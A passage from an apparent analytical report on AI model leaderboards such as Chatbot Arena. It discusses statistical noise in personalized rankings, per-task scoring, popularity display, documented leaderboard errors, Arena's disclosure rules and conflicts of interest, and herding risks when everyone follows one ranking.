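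Their five rankings together cover 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner a high enough chance of winning, and a vote counts toward the 96% if any of the five covers it. This standard is generous. If one ranking puts model A far above model B and another does the reverse, the two cover every vote between A and B, even if voters chose at random. The 96% is therefore weak evidence that users fall into five groups.

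Rankings for individual users are even harder to estimate. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation with the overall ranking was only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change a little after each contest. They conclude that the overall ranking misleads most users about which model to choose.

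Noise could explain much of this. Users asked an average of about 59 questions each, and the dataset had 20 models. With one contest per question, each model would have about six contests per user, giving its win rate a standard error of 20 percentage points. Even users with identical tastes would get very different rankings. The large gap between the two methods also suggests that there is too little data to settle the matter. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted a user's Elo ratings from their topics and writing style with 35% less error than by assuming everyone was average. But they measured this on only 18 users, and chose the predictor's design by its results on those same users.

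The best evidence that tailored rankings help comes from a live test. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a system that predicts a separate ranking of models for each question and can combine the rankings for all of a company's past questions. Arena's overall ranking may be of little use for choosing a model to write SQL database queries, for example, because only 0.6% of Arena's questions involved them. In January 2025, a version of the system that sent each question to a suitable model took first place on Arena, 25 points ahead of the previous leader. By Arena's formula, that lead corresponds to a win rate of about 54% against the previous leader, a modest gain that reflects only the preferences of Arena's voters.

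A ranking personalized to each user is hard for anyone else to check, and it requires users to share their questions. It could also create a new kind of herding. If one system produces everyone's rankings, its mistakes can affect all of its users, and they may not notice because their lists look different.

### Scores by task, with prices

Scores for each task are easier to check than a personal ranking, and showing prices beside them gives readers a reason to choose differently. If every reader had seen in September that Opus cost half as much as Fable and scored 2 points lower, many would presumably have picked Opus. None of the studies here tested this. A price per token can also mislead, because some models use many more tokens than others for the same job.

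Splitting a ranking by task makes the scores less precise. If an operator divides its votes evenly among 20 categories, the margins of error become about 4.5 times as wide. Splitting also gives models more chances to finish first by luck. If ten equally good models compete in 20 categories and the results are independent, any given model has an 88% chance of leading at least one. Its developer can then truthfully advertise a first place that was due to chance. Readers faced with 20 columns may also go back to using only the one the site shows first.

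### Hiding or shuffling popularity

Sites that rank models by usage could stop sorting them by popularity, hide the counts, or show only broad bands such as "over a million downloads". The evidence comes mainly from the Music Lab experiment, where sorting songs by downloads made success more unequal. The benefit for AI models is uncertain, since Shen and Sood detected no effect when they inflated the counts for Python packages.

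Hiding a model's popularity removes the temptation to copy others, but it also removes useful information, because a large user base has its own benefits. Showing popularity in broad bands keeps most of this information while concealing small leads.

Random order does little harm when models are nearly equal. If Arena had shuffled its top ten in September 2026, a visitor who chose the first model listed would have got one about 7.5 points below the leader on average, assuming evenly spaced scores. The leader would beat such a model only 51% of the time. Where the leader is far ahead, as in front-end web development, shuffling would steer some visitors to a clearly worse model.

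### Errors, disclosure and who pays

A better formula doesn't help if the table contains mistakes. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,045 leaderboards in 2024 and confirmed 476 problems, most of which fell into eight recurring types:

- confusing, missing or duplicate entries
- outdated or mismatched information
- display errors
- pages that were unavailable or didn't respond

One leaderboard listed hundreds of scores of −1, which is impossible. Another reported that models had received no worked examples when they had received ten. About 19% of the leaderboards had no links to papers, code or websites for the models they ranked, and about 62% included results that other people had produced. By the time of the study, 43% of the confirmed problems had been fixed, some by the researchers. The researchers didn't measure whether the errors changed what people adopted.

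Arena's rules have changed since it was a research project. Under an earlier LMArena policy, a public model needed 3,000 votes to be listed, or fewer if its score was already clearly different from its neighbours'. LMArena also marked scores when more than ten models had been in private testing at once. Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes, though it says models typically get more. The lower minimum can raise the standard error by about 70%, so luck can affect a new model's first published score more.

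Arena's policy, updated on April 30, 2026, now requires a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model if it isn't public within two weeks or turns out to be different. This should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 mismatch. But Arena says a variant that loses in private testing still gets no public score. Publishing the number of variants tested would show readers how hard a developer had tried to please voters, without revealing anything about the rejected models.

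Arena also has a financial interest in the companies it ranks, because some of them buy its evaluations. Its annualized revenue more than tripled between January and October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*. Its investors include the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell, which also sell AI products. Arena has a strong reason to stay honest, because developers would pay less for evaluations that nobody trusted. Blind voting also makes it hard to favour a customer directly. But Arena decides how often each model appears, which categories to feature, and how to adjust for style, and any of these choices can change the rankings without changing any votes.

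Bias could also develop without a deliberate decision to favour anyone. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2025 that some of Arena's problems may have emerged gradually, as design choices and concessions to large developers accumulated. An outside auditor with the customer list could check whether developers' ranks improved after they started paying, relative to their results on benchmarks that Arena doesn't run. If the operator also announced changes to the formula before calculating their effect on the ranking, it couldn't choose the version that suited its customers.

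### The case for a common ranking

Some coordination on one ranking is useful. Hays and colleagues note that shared evaluations give researchers common targets, help organizations buy models, and help investors find promising developers. A single ranking also collects more votes than 20 small ones would, and makes it harder for developers to advertise only the ranking they happened to win.

But when the ranking is wrong, everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. In the earlier example, 1,000 companies choose between two models, the ranking is right 75% of the time, and each company's own test is right 70% of the time.

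| Companies that follow the ranking | Wrong choices if the ranking is right | Wrong choices if the ranking is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 500 | 150 | 650 | 275 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 250 |

If each wrong choice does the same harm however many others make it, all 1,000 companies should follow the ranking. But widespread failure may be disproportionately bad, for example if an attacker can use one weakness against every company at once. If harm grows with the square of the number of wrong choices, only about 80 companies should follow the ranking, and the rest should rely on their own tests.

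Showing nearly equal models as tied, or shuffling their order, can reduce herding while losing relatively little useful information, because the ranking says little about which of those models is better. Hiding the whole ranking would also remove useful guidance where one model is much better, and this would most hurt the companies least able to run their own tests.
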